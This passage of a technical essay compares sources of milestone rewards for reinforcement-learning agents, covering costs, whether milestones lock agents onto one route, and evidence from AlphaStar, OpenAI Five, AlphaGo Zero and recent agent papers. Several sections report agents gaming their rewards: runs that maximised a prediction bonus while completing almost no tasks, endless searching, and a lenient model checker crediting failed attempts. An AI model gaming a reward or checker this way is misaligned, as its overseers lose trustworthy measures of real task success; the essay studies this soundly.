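- The agent attempts each task 40 times, in five groups of eight, and each attempt has 20 steps. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 attempts for 800 tasks, or 15 per task.
- People cost $40 an hour. They need 30 minutes to write and test the checkpoints for a task, or an hour to record and review one demonstration.
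- A model writes or revises a milestone list for 10 cents, about the price of a CM2 checklist. With the agent's own successes, it does this up to five times per task. An agent that invents tasks needs about 19 proposals for each one that passes the filters, also at 10 cents each.
- A model that checks every step reads 4,000 tokens, the small units of text and images that determine its price, at $1 per million. Dividing Lù and colleagues' costs by the tokens read gives $0.79 per million for GPT-5.5 and $1.19 for Claude Opus 4.7.
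- Training uses eight graphics processors at $2 an hour each, and checking slows it down as much as in Zheng and colleagues' measurements.

| Source | Writing | Total with embeddings | Total with a model checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | $100 | $220 | $4,500 |
| Agent's own successes | $500 | $620 | $4,900 |
| Agent that invents tasks | $1,900 | $2,020 | $6,300 |
| People | $20,000 | $20,120 | $24,400 |
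| Expert demonstrations | $40,100 | $40,220 | $44,500 |

Checking every step with a model costs $4,400, made up of $3,200 in fees and $1,200 for idle processors. That is 44 times the cost of having the planner write the milestones. The totals exclude the cost of running the attempts, which is the same for every source.

If every source used the same checker, the number of attempts wouldn't change the ranking, because each total would rise by the same amount. But people can often write a checkpoint as a short program that costs almost nothing to run, whereas a planner's sentences may need a model to interpret them. If running such a program costs no more than using embeddings, people would cost about $20,100 and the planner $4,500. People would become cheaper than the planner only above about 185 attempts per task.

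Costs also depend on the length of attempts. With 120 steps per attempt, close to the median in Lù and colleagues' recordings, the planner's total rises to about $26,500, while people with programs cost about $20,700. At that length, people become cheaper after about 31 attempts per task. Longer tasks probably also take longer to annotate. If each one takes an hour instead of 30 minutes, people become cheaper after about 62 attempts.

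The ranking is much less sensitive to wages. With 20-step attempts, checkpoints written by people would cost as little as the planner's only if the writers earned less than about $9 an hour or finished each task's checkpoints in under seven minutes. The estimate for demonstrations is the least certain. They would cost $286,000 at 7.15 hours per recording, but they are the most expensive source either way.

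The comparison changes most when a programmer writes one detector for the whole environment. If the detector takes 80 hours to write, it costs $3,200 regardless of the number of tasks. That is already less than the planner with a model checker, which would cost $45,000 for 10,000 tasks. The planner with embeddings would still cost about $2,200 for that many tasks, if the developer can accept roughly one wrong match in five.

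### Tasks the agent has never solved

Suppose an agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts but reaches the planner's first milestone once in five. In 83% of groups of eight attempts, at least one reaches that milestone and at least one does not, so GRPO can learn from the difference immediately. A method that depends on the agent's own successes has no milestones for the task until the agent first succeeds, and the chance of that happening in the 40 attempts the budget allows is only 4%.

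The planner's advantage depends on the agent sometimes reaching the first milestone. If the agent reaches it once in 100 attempts, only 8% of groups provide a signal, and if the agent never reaches it, none do. MiRA's planner can't detect this problem because it isn't given any failed attempts. A person who reads the failures can add an earlier milestone, and a developer could also give those failures to a planner.

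Demonstrations offer two ways around the problem of reaching the first milestone. A developer can sample states from the recording so closely that the first one is only a step or two from the start. If the environment can restore saved states, the agent can instead begin near the end of the recording, as Salimans and Chen's did, and doesn't need to reach a first milestone. An agent that writes its own subgoals can always choose one within reach, though it may choose one that is too easy.

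A developer could also start with a planner's list and revise it after the agent's first success. ADMIRE's revision prompt needs only an existing list and a successful attempt, so it should work with a list from any source. Zheng and colleagues did not test this combination. In the budget, the combination would cost at most $600, excluding the cost of checking.

### Matching the source to the tasks

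An agent that already completes a fair proportion of its tasks can supply its own milestones cheaply. In ADMIRE's experiments with the larger model, adaptive milestones worked about as well as human-written ones, so there was little sign that paying annotators would have helped. A planner is better when the agent rarely finishes a task but usually makes some progress. The planner's milestones cost so little that most of the money is better spent on a good checker.

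When thousands of tasks share an environment that reports events clearly, a detector is probably the most worthwhile thing to build. Checkpoints for individual tasks are easier to justify when attempts are long, or when only someone inside an organisation can tell progress from mere activity.

Developers who have tools but no tasks can let the agent invent tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did, but they should still budget for a set of real test tasks.

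Recording demonstrations for every task just to obtain milestones is hard to justify. If a developer already has recordings for imitation training, extracting key states from them costs about as much as using a planner. If not, it makes more sense to record only the tasks the agent never solves. If 7.3% of the 1,000 tasks remained unsolved, as in ADMIRE's training, the 73 recordings would cost about $2,900.

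## Whether agents learn the annotated route or any route that works

Most milestone lists describe one route through a task, because the person, model or recording they came from supplied only one. The agent may find another route that works better. If it earns reward for milestones that only the listed route passes through, training could pull it back to that route. A short calculation shows when this should happen, but few researchers have checked whether it does.

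### When a worse route earns more

Route-specific milestones add more reward to the annotated route than to other routes. Training makes behaviour with a higher average reward more common, so it should favour the annotated route whenever the extra milestone reward is greater than the reward the agent loses by succeeding less often.

Suppose an agent can do the GitLab task by going through the to-do list (route A) or by opening a notification (route B). The milestones are logging in, reaching the list, reviewing it, and picking out the top item. On route A, the agent succeeds 60% of the time. It reaches all four milestones when it succeeds and two in an average failure, so it collects 3.2 on average. On route B, it succeeds 70% of the time but never sees the list, so it collects only the login milestone. If success earns 1 and each milestone earns $w$, the average rewards are

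$$R_A = 0.6 + 3.2w, \qquad R_B = 0.7 + w$$

At 0.1 per milestone, the agent gets 0.92 from route A and 0.80 from route B, even though route A fails more often. Route A gives more reward only when each milestone is worth more than about 0.045, so even a total of 0.25 spread evenly over the four milestones is enough to favour it.

An agent that maximises its average reward won't give up more success than the milestone rewards make up for, so milestone rewards totalling 0.25 can lower its success rate by at most 25 percentage points. If both routes succeed equally often, even a small milestone reward makes the agent prefer route A, but this doesn't hurt the user unless route A later stops working.

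GRPO can break this limit because the size of the milestone reward cancels out when every attempt in a group fails. On a harder version of the task, the success rate might be 6% on route A and 7% on route B. In a group with four attempts on each route, all eight would then fail 58% of the time. The failed attempts on route A will usually have reached more milestones, so training on these groups pushes the agent towards route A even if a milestone earns only 0.001.

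All of this assumes the agent tries both routes. An agent that has never opened a notification won't learn route B from an outcome reward either, so a habit of using the list doesn't prove that milestones caused it.

### What weakens the pull

A required milestone adds the same reward to every successful attempt, so it doesn't favour one success over another. It can still slightly favour one route, because failed attempts can earn the milestone reward too. Suppose the only milestone is finding the right item. On route A, the agent finds it 90% of the time but often clicks the wrong line afterwards. On route B, it finds the item 75% of the time and nearly always opens it. With the same success rates as before, the milestone reward would have to exceed about 0.67 for route A to earn more on average.

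Developers can also use potential-based shaping, the strict form of MiRA's progress reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it preserves the best policy. Each step earns $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount and the *potential* $\Phi$ could be the share of milestones reached. The discounted shaping total over an attempt of $T$ steps is then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential drops to zero when the attempt ends, every attempt from the same start gets the same shaping total, whichever route it took. For this to work, the potential must be a fixed function of the state, the state must include which milestones the agent has reached, and the shaping must use the same discount as the task. MiRA's agent instead keeps its final progress reward, so a success with more measured progress still earns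 more.

The guarantee applies to the best policy, and GRPO can fail before an agent gets near it. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents in ALFWorld a reward for changes in how well they predicted their next observation. This reward could add at most 0.1 to an attempt, compared with 10 for completing the task. Even so, every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under ordinary GRPO ended with nearly perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks.

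The cause was the division by the standard deviation. This version of GRPO compared rewards across every step in a group, about 200 steps, so rewards that cancelled out over an attempt still differed slightly from step to step. When every attempt failed, these small differences made up most of the remaining variation, and the division scaled them up to the size of ordinary reward differences. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the final success rate was 1% or less each time. Without the division, the agents did about as well as agents with no prediction reward.

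Milestones may be safer to reward than predictions, because an agent can make its surroundings more predictable by doing nothing useful, but it usually can't reach the to-do list that way. The theorem also doesn't cover the prediction reward, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on a small weight, or on rewards that cancel out, when training with GRPO.

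Fading the milestone reward during training has a similar weakness. If each milestone starts at 0.1 and loses 1% per epoch, as in ADMIRE's schedule, it falls below the 0.045 threshold after 79 epochs. By then the agent may have stopped trying route B, leaving few attempts to show that B is better. When Zheng and colleagues removed the fading from ADMIRE, success on MobileMiniWob++ rose only from 61.1% to 62.0%, or about one task, but they didn't measure the effect on routes. In one of Wang's runs, the reward's weight had already fallen by about a third when performance began to decline, and the run still collapsed. The only schedule that avoided collapse withdrew the reward early, while the agent was still improving.

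A developer can also make milestone rewards depend on the outcome. Here are the average rewards for the two GitLab routes at 0.1 per milestone, with the amount above which route A wins:

| When milestones earn reward | Route A | Route B | Route A wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every attempt | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.045 |
| Only in successes | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.059 |
| Only in failures | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

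Giving milestone rewards only to successful attempts barely helps, and it removes them from failed attempts, where they are most useful to GRPO. Giving them only to failed attempts looks better, because it still ranks the failures and rewards every success equally. A failure that reaches every milestone must still receive well below 1, or the agent has little incentive to finish the task. ADMIRE has separate rules for successes and failures but rewards milestones in both, so a success on an unlisted route still receives less.

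### What trained agents have done

In one of the few direct observations, Zheng and colleagues counted how often an agent reached each of four milestones while it learned to delete a note in Markor, a note-taking app. With a fixed list, most hits were on the first two milestones, and hits on the later ones fell off sharply. With a list that ADMIRE kept updating, the agent continued to reach all four until late in training. They attribute the drop to the agent drifting away from the fixed path as it learned.

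The agent left the route set by the fixed list and stopped hitting the later milestones. If the list had locked the agent into that route, hits on those milestones should have stayed high. The harm was that, once the agent left the route, milestone hits no longer separated promising attempts from poor ones.

This is only one task, and we can't tell from hit counts alone whether the agent found another way to succeed or just got stuck. The checker also exaggerates any departure from the annotated route, because an agent that skips one milestone can't earn credit for later ones. The milestone reward was also fairly small. At the start of training, a match with a similarity of 0.8 added 0.24 to a step that already earned 1 in a successful attempt, and the amount shrank as training went on. A larger reward might have kept the agent on the annotated route.

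The agent that Wang and colleagues trained with MiRA also missed at least one subgoal in about 40% of its successes, although some of those misses may be the checker's errors.

Some evidence points the other way. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DARS, a method that rewards an agent as it meets a task's requirements. In one experiment, a language model answered factual questions by searching a collection of documents. It earned credit for an intermediate fact only if a search result contained that fact, so recalling it from memory earned nothing. On 350 new questions, the agent trained with DARS searched before every answer. An agent trained with GiGPO, which had no such milestones, answered 31% of them without searching.

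Searching is a route-specific milestone because a model that already knows the answer can skip it, yet the agent with milestones always searched. Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish the cause. A developer may also want this habit, because a user can check an answer that comes from a document. The annotated route wasn't worse, since DARS was 41.6% accurate on held-out questions in the main experiment, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO.

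Accuracy improved only with a particular mix of rewards. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only finding facts, the agent eventually searched again and again without answering. When they used only the reward terms tied to committing to an answer, it stopped searching. The repeated searching resembles the boat circling in CoastRunners, but finding the same fact twice adds nothing to the reward, so it is more likely that the agent had learned to search without learning when to stop.

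Agents can also satisfy a checker that misses part of the task. Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge progress, and tested two versions of its prompt on 123 recorded attempts at household chores. The first version gave nearly full marks to about six of the 51 failed attempts. It could not count objects, so when the task was to put two pillows on a sofa, it tracked only one. The second version, which counted objects and checked their identity, gave nearly full marks to about one failed attempt.

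It is hard to find a study that compares agents trained with and without milestones on how many routes they use, how long their paths are, or how well they do on other routes. So agents could often be getting locked into a route without anyone noticing, because they still succeed on the benchmark.

### Milestones that leave the route open

The simplest remedy is to reward results instead of the actions that produced them. *GlobalRAG* (2025) does this for questions that require several facts. Its reward compares the agent's answer to each subquestion with a reference answer, regardless of how the agent found it. An earlier method, StepSearch, rewarded the wording of the agent's search queries, which *GlobalRAG* says "overly constrains exploration".

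Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. The agent earns the same credit for naming the director whether it searched for the film's title or for an award the film won. But the reward is still based on a plan with two subquestions. If the agent finds a page that gives the birthplace without naming the director, it answers correctly but loses half the subquestion reward.

A separate list for each route would also help. Suppose route B's list has two milestones, logging in and opening the notification, and each attempt earns credit on the list it fits best. If successes on route B reach both milestones and failures reach one, the average is 1.7 milestones per attempt. At 0.1 per milestone, route B earns 0.87, which is still less than route A's 0.92, because A's list is longer. Rewarding the fraction of a list completed fixes this. If a complete list is worth 0.4, route A earns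 0.92 and route B earns 1.04. Alternative lists therefore need equal totals, or the reward will favor the route with more detailed notes.

Qian and colleagues build on a distance reward that comes from a map of the group's attempts and avoids separate lists. If one attempt succeeds through the to-do list and another through a notification, both pages lie one step from success and get the same credit. A route that no attempt has completed isn't on the map.

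Another option is to penalise clear mistakes and leave progress unrewarded. *HIPIF* (2026) trains an agent that writes its own subgoals, and penalises it for naming an object that isn't there or for repeating an action and getting the same result. Neither route A nor route B would be penalised if the agent made no such mistakes. Among failed attempts, though, the penalties only separate those that made these mistakes from those that didn't, so an agent that nearly finished can score the same as one that wandered.

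### Letting the agent choose the order

Many tasks have parts that the agent can do in any order, but a plain list doesn't show this. Chen and colleagues replace the list with a *dependency graph*, which links each requirement to the ones it depends on. In their example of buying a body lotion, the size and scent depend on having chosen the right type of product, but the price limit doesn't depend on anything else.

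After each attempt, a language model reads the whole record. For each step, it reports which requirements the agent met, which it broke, and which it repaired. A repair removes the fault, but the requirement counts again only when there is evidence that the agent has met it. A program then calculates progress:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i w_i, \qquad w_i = e^{-\lambda d_i}$$

Here $M$ is the number of requirements, and $S_i$ is 1 if requirement $i$ is met and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 1 unless requirement $i$ depends on a broken requirement. In that case, $d_i$ counts the links to the nearest broken requirement, and $\lambda$ sets how fast credit shrinks with each link. The reward for a step is the change in $\Phi$, so the agent loses reward when it undoes a requirement it had met.

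Suppose the agent has met all four requirements and then switches to a body wash of the same size and scent. If $\lambda$ is 1, the credit changes like this:

| What the agent does | Type | Size | Scent | Price | Progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right lotion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| Switches to body wash | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
| Switches back to the lotion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.57 |

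Most of the experiments cap the reward for any single step at 0.3 in either direction. The detour still earns nothing overall. If the requirements formed a chain from type to size to scent to price, the same mistake would cut progress to 0.14, because the price would lose almost all its credit just for being last.

Chen and colleagues tested this by forcing the requirements for WebShop purchases into a chain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 49.0% of purchases with the chain and 63.2% with the graph, which is fairly direct evidence that a made-up order can do harm. The evidence that the graph helps is weaker, because after 150 training steps the small model reached 63.0% with DARS at its usual cap and 65.9% with GiGPO alone. When the reward was added in a different way, DARS was five points ahead at step 150, but GiGPO had caught up by step 200.

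DARS did better on ALFWorld, where the small model's final success rate was 96.9%, compared with 86.9% for GiGPO. Each figure comes from one training run. Reducing credit for work that followed an unrepaired mistake also worked better there than removing the credit. In a separate set of runs, the best scores were 84.2% when such work earned no credit, 90.2% when it kept full credit, and 94.3% with a moderate reduction.

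The graph is useful only if the language model reports accurately on each attempt. Reviewers checked 54 of the model's reports on ALFWorld attempts, chosen to include difficult cases, and found major errors in eight. A false link in the graph would also bring back the fixed order that the graph is supposed to remove.

Even a correct graph lets the agent change only the order in which it meets the requirements. Progress is averaged over all of them, so an agent that skips one loses credit. This works for WebShop, where the requirements come from the shopper's request and every correct purchase has to meet them. With the two GitLab routes, though, a graph with separate entries for the list and the notification would reward the agent for visiting both. The developer would need an entry that either page can satisfy, and DARS has no rule for that. In the DARS mathematics experiments without tools,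 the language model derives the steps partly from a reference solution, so a different proof could miss some of them.

### Telling preference from dependence

An agent that always uses the to-do list may be unable to do the task any other way, or it may be able to but use the list anyway. Its success rate on the original task is the same in both cases.

To test whether an agent has learned only the annotated route, a developer could remove the To-Do icon and the list page from a test copy of GitLab, leave the notifications working, and see whether the agent still opens the right item. The test also needs a second agent, trained on the same tasks with the same number of attempts but only an outcome reward, because training can narrow an agent's behaviour even without milestones. Feng and colleagues found this when their GiGPO agent's attempts became more and more alike. A third agent, trained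 only on required milestones, would show whether the route-specific milestones caused the narrowing.

A blocked route tests two skills at once, because the agent has to find another route and then complete it. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) presents a method that can separate these skills. One agent, the *reacher*, acts until it gets to a state exactly two actions from success. The program confirms the distance by trying the possible actions. It then copies that state exactly, including the history of the attempt, and different agents, the *solvers*, continue from the copies.

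Liu and Qian used this to compare a 7-billion-parameter model after imitation training with a version that had also been through reinforcement learning. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, the imitation-trained agent got within two actions of success in 13.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for the other agent. When both agents continued from the same 115 states, the imitation-trained agent finished from 56.5% of them and the other from 95.7%. Reinforcement learning had improved both skills, but the larger difference was in getting close to success.

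They didn't study milestones or routes, but a developer could adapt the method by choosing the starting states according to route. Some copies would start partway along the to-do list route and others partway along the notification route, all at the same distance from success. An agent trained with milestones and one trained without them would then continue from each copy. These are the results to expect:

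| What the agent has learned | Both routes open | List blocked | Started on the notification route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any route that works | Uses the route with more successes | Still succeeds | Finishes |
| A preference for the list | Uses the list | Still succeeds | Finishes, or goes back to the list and finishes there |
| Only the list route | Uses the list | Fails | Goes back to the list or gets stuck |

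An agent that goes back to the list can fit either of the last two rows, so the developer should repeat that test with the list blocked.

Two actions is probably too short a distance for this purpose. Once the notification is open, the agent only has to follow a link, which it might manage even if it has never used that route. Longer distances are harder to confirm. If 20 actions are possible at every step, a program has to try 400 sequences to check two steps ahead and 160,000 to check four. A developer could instead use known solutions for each route, which would show that a state can lead to success within a given number of actions, though a shorter way might exist.

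Comparing the agents only on attempts in which they chose the notification route themselves would also be a mistake. One agent might choose it only on easy tasks, which would make it look better at that route than it is. Liu and Qian found that a similar filter reversed the direction of one of their results, although with a wide margin of error. Starting every agent from the same copied states avoids this problem.

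With 100 tasks and success rates near 50%, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between two agents could be due to chance. The developer would also need several training runs of each kind, since two agents trained the same way can learn different routes.

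## Whether milestones designed by people hold agents to human strategies

People who write milestones usually describe how a person would do the task. An agent rewarded for following that description might stop improving at some level, or it might just end up doing the task the human way. The clearest evidence comes from games. OpenAI Five, trained on a reward its developers designed by hand, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, so human-designed rewards don't have to keep an agent at human level. It is much harder to establish whether they keep an agent below the level it could otherwise reach.

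### Two versions of the claim

The performance version of the claim is that an agent trained on milestones designed by people ends up performing worse than it would have without them, however long it trains. The strategy version is that the agent keeps using the strategies the milestones describe, whether or not this hurts its performance.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the performance of a policy $\pi$, and let $H$ be the set of policies that follow the human strategies. If training always found the best policy available, holding the agent to $H$ would cost

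$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in H} J(\pi)$$

Restricting an agent to $H$ doesn't lower the best performance it can reach if one of the best policies is in $H$. Suppose milestones make an agent go through the GitLab to-do list, and it opens the right item every time. No other route can have a higher success rate, so the strategy version is true and the performance version is false. The agent may do better than its annotators, who sometimes click the wrong line, while only doing things they would recognise.

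The answer can change if $J$ also counts actions. Typing the item's own address takes one action, while the list route takes three, so an agent that always uses the list is slower than it needs to be.

Training often fails to find the best policy, which makes a ceiling difficult to spot. These are invented success rates for two agents:

| Training attempts | With human milestones | Outcome reward only |
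|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 70% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 85% |

A researcher who stopped after 10,000 attempts would correctly conclude that milestones help a great deal at that point. The ceiling appears only in the last row, and few developers can afford to train that long to look for it.

### AlphaStar and human build orders

The closest published case to a test is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues rewarded the agent for following strategies taken from human games.

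DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. From each recording, a program extracted the *build order*, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player made. It also listed every kind of unit, building, effect and upgrade that appeared in the game.

During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar received one of these recorded strategies and earned extra reward for matching it. For the build order, the reward depended on *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If the person built a barracks, a refinery and a factory, and AlphaStar built only the barracks and the factory, the distance was 1. For the longer list, the reward depended on how many entries differed. AlphaStar also received a reward of 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and was penalized when its choices differed from those of the imitation-trained agent.

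A build order is much like a list of route-specific milestones, since a player can win without following it. However, AlphaStar was trained on strategies from many different games, so its reward didn't favour a single route. Each kind of reward for matching a strategy was also active only 25% of the time, and in some of the training the agent was free to choose its own strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data by adding one use of it at a time. The ratings work like chess ratings, with a program that never acts fixed at 0:

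| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
| Penalty for straying from the imitation-trained agent added | 1,400 |
| Recorded strategies and matching rewards added | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's own "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Adding recorded strategies and rewards for matching them raised the agent's rating by a further 140 points. By the paper's rating formula, an agent with that lead would win about six games in ten against the version without them.

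Rewarding human strategies therefore seems to have made the agent stronger, although the last row adds two things at once. AlphaStar could see which strategy it was supposed to follow and earned reward for following it, so either change could explain the gain. All these agents also trained for a limited number of steps, on one map and with one of the game's three races. The experiment is good evidence that human strategies speed up learning, but those strategies might still limit how strong an agent can become with more training.

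The full version of AlphaStar trained for 44 days and then played anonymously on the game's official server. It chose its own strategies in those games and ranked above 99.8% of players. If the people whose recorded games it had learned from were typical of the top 22% of players, AlphaStar was better than about 99% of them.

AlphaStar wasn't clearly better than the best human players. Its rating was 6,275 with its strongest race, while Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,334. Human data may have held AlphaStar back, but so may the limits that Vinyals and colleagues placed on its view of the map and the speed of its actions to make the games fair.

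AlphaStar offers some evidence that milestones designed by people hold agents to human strategies. Its controls let it select any set of units, wherever they were, which people can't do as flexibly. Vinyals and colleagues report that it didn't seem to take advantage of this, and they attribute that to what it had learned from people. Yet the mix of units it built changed considerably during training, so it didn't keep every human habit. AlphaStar was also trained to imitate people and penalized for straying from what it learned that way, which could also explain the habits it kept. The rewards for following build orders may have had little to do with them.

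### OpenAI Five and a hand-designed reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 actions per hero for an agent. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained OpenAI Five by having it play against itself. Its reward covered events that experienced players generally consider good or bad. They chose the list and the amounts at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and made only small changes later. These are some of the entries:

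| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Spending one second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

A barracks seems to be worth more than the game itself, but every reward except the one for winning shrank as the game went on. After $T$ minutes, the program multiplied it by

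$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

A barracks destroyed after 40 minutes therefore earned about 0.78, while a win still earned 5. Berner and colleagues added this rule because heroes become so powerful late in the game that the final stages would otherwise dominate training. The rule also made intermediate rewards smallest when teams were closest to winning or losing.

Most of these rewards allow many different strategies, because almost any way of winning involves collecting gold and destroying buildings, much as most routes to a diamond in Minecraft involve a pickaxe. The penalty for being in the wrong lane is more restrictive, because it enforces a particular division of heroes among the lanes, the main paths between the two bases. One minute in the wrong lane carries a penalty of 9 before other adjustments, which is more than the reward for a win. However, the lane assignments varied at random between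 games, so the agent practised with many divisions.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. These games used only 17 of the 117 available heroes, so the result doesn't cover the whole of Dota 2. It still clearly shows that an agent can surpass people while earning rewards that people designed.

OpenAI Five might have become stronger without its milestone rewards. To look into this, Berner and colleagues trained a smaller version that earned reward only for winning. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a simple scripted opponent and 254 for the version that beat OG. The latter had a far larger training run, so the gap between the two versions is weak evidence of the reward's effect. A better comparison is with a similar agent trained on the full reward, which learned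 much faster.

The agent trained only on wins also seemed to play differently. Berner and colleagues watched its games and found that it was less effective early on but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This might be the beginning of another strategy, or it might just be what an agent learns first when all the reward comes at the end. They didn't continue the experiment long enough to tell which.

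OpenAI Five also used fixed scripts, written by people, to decide which items the heroes bought and in what order they learned their abilities. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have become stronger if it had made these decisions itself. Scripts are stricter than milestones because the agent can't depart from a script even when doing so would win the game, whereas it can skip a milestone and earn back the lost reward by winning more often.

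### AlphaGo Zero and human examples

People often cite AlphaGo Zero as proof that human knowledge limits AI. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this 2017 program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned the board game Go by playing itself, starting with random moves. The researchers gave it the rules and a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

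AlphaGo Lee started by learning from human games, but that was only one of several differences between it and AlphaGo Zero, which also used a better neural network. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). The 100–0 score therefore doesn't measure how much the human games held AlphaGo Lee back.

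AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used much the same algorithm and network as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and board features chosen by people. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Human input may have kept AlphaGo Master below AlphaGo Zero's level, but it's impossible to tell from the match whether the human games or the features were responsible, or whether more training would have closed the gap. Human input did not keep AlphaGo Master at human level, since it had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

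The evidence on strategy is stronger. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the opening sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning to play differently from humans.

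None of this tests milestones, because Silver and colleagues removed human examples, and AlphaGo Zero's reward had no intermediate goals to remove. Examples make some moves much more likely than others, so they can narrow an agent's behaviour before it receives any reward, whereas a milestone affects only behaviour that the agent tries.

### The bitter lesson and the first success

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a broader argument against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees a pattern across 70 years of research. Researchers build what they know into their programs, which improve but then level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. Eventually, a simpler method that uses far more computation for search or learning overtakes these programs.

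Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but limits progress later. Its examples include chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Milestones also contain human knowledge, because a person decides which intermediate states matter, so they may help an agent at first and hold it back later.

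But Sutton's evidence concerns whole research programmes, and several of his reasons are about the researchers, who have limited time, become attached to their approach, and make additions that leave a method harder to scale up. These reasons apply less to a short list of milestones, which a developer can easily delete. OpenAI Five also used a great deal of both human knowledge and large-scale computation. Sutton accepts that the two don't have to conflict, though he thinks they usually do in practice.

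The main reply to Sutton is that an agent can't learn from a success it never has. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that already fights well with ground units. Its first clumsy attempts to use aircraft will make it lose more often, so training discourages them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, the agent would have to build and use them well over thousands of steps, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Human build orders address this by making the agent practise strategies that don't yet help it win.

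Learning from scratch is much easier in Go than on the web. When two copies of a program play each other, one of them wins, even if both play at random, so every game provides a signal. A web agent has no opponent, and all eight of its attempts to open a GitLab item can fail, which leaves it no signal to learn from. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore weak evidence that a web agent could do without milestones. Self-play isn't always enough in games either, since AlphaStar made little progress with it when it had no human data.

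Silver and Sutton have since applied a related argument to language models, in an essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an action without measuring its consequences. They argue this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the expert doesn't appreciate.

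The objection is strongest when the reward depends entirely on an expert's judgment. If an agent is rewarded only for matching a demonstrator's actions, it gets nothing for a better action. If it is also rewarded for the outcome, it can still receive reward for succeeding by a route the milestone author never considered, though the milestones might make that route less attractive.

### What language-model agents have shown

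*Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (TechTalks, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1, a model that became much better at complex reasoning through reinforcement learning with a simple reward signal. This shows that a simple reward can work well on some problems, but not whether human milestones would have limited what the model learned. Testing that would require training the same model with human milestones and comparing the two.

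ADMIRE's experiments compared agents with and without human milestones, and the larger agent performed better with them. But even with them it failed more than half of the AndroidWorld tasks, so if human milestones limited agents to the level of a competent person, the results probably wouldn't show it.

BEACON's agent, by contrast, completed so many of ALFWorld's chores that an unusual strategy could hardly raise the success rate. An agent could always search the cupboards in the order a person would and still score as well as one that has found a quicker way. The number of steps would be a better measure here, as long as researchers compared it on tasks that both agents complete.

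The MiRA agent did better at its web tasks than the planner that wrote its subgoals, which is evidence that a planner's own skill does not limit the agent's performance. However, the planner was a model, and people would probably have done better at the tasks.

The DARS experiment comes closest to providing evidence that milestones designed by people hold agents to human strategies. Its agent always searched before answering. If the milestones caused this, they changed the agent's strategy without lowering its accuracy.

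These results don't settle the performance version of the question for language-model agents. They also don't show that an agent trained on human-written milestones can find a faster or more reliable route than its annotators used.

### When a ceiling is likely

Milestones limit an agent's performance only if they discourage a better strategy. The main risk comes from milestones that are specific to one route to the goal, especially if they all come from the same route. AlphaStar's build orders were route-specific, but there were enough of them to expose the agent to many strategies.

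The size of the milestone reward also matters, as in the two-route GitLab calculation. An agent has good reason to ignore a small bonus if doing so lets it win 20% more often.

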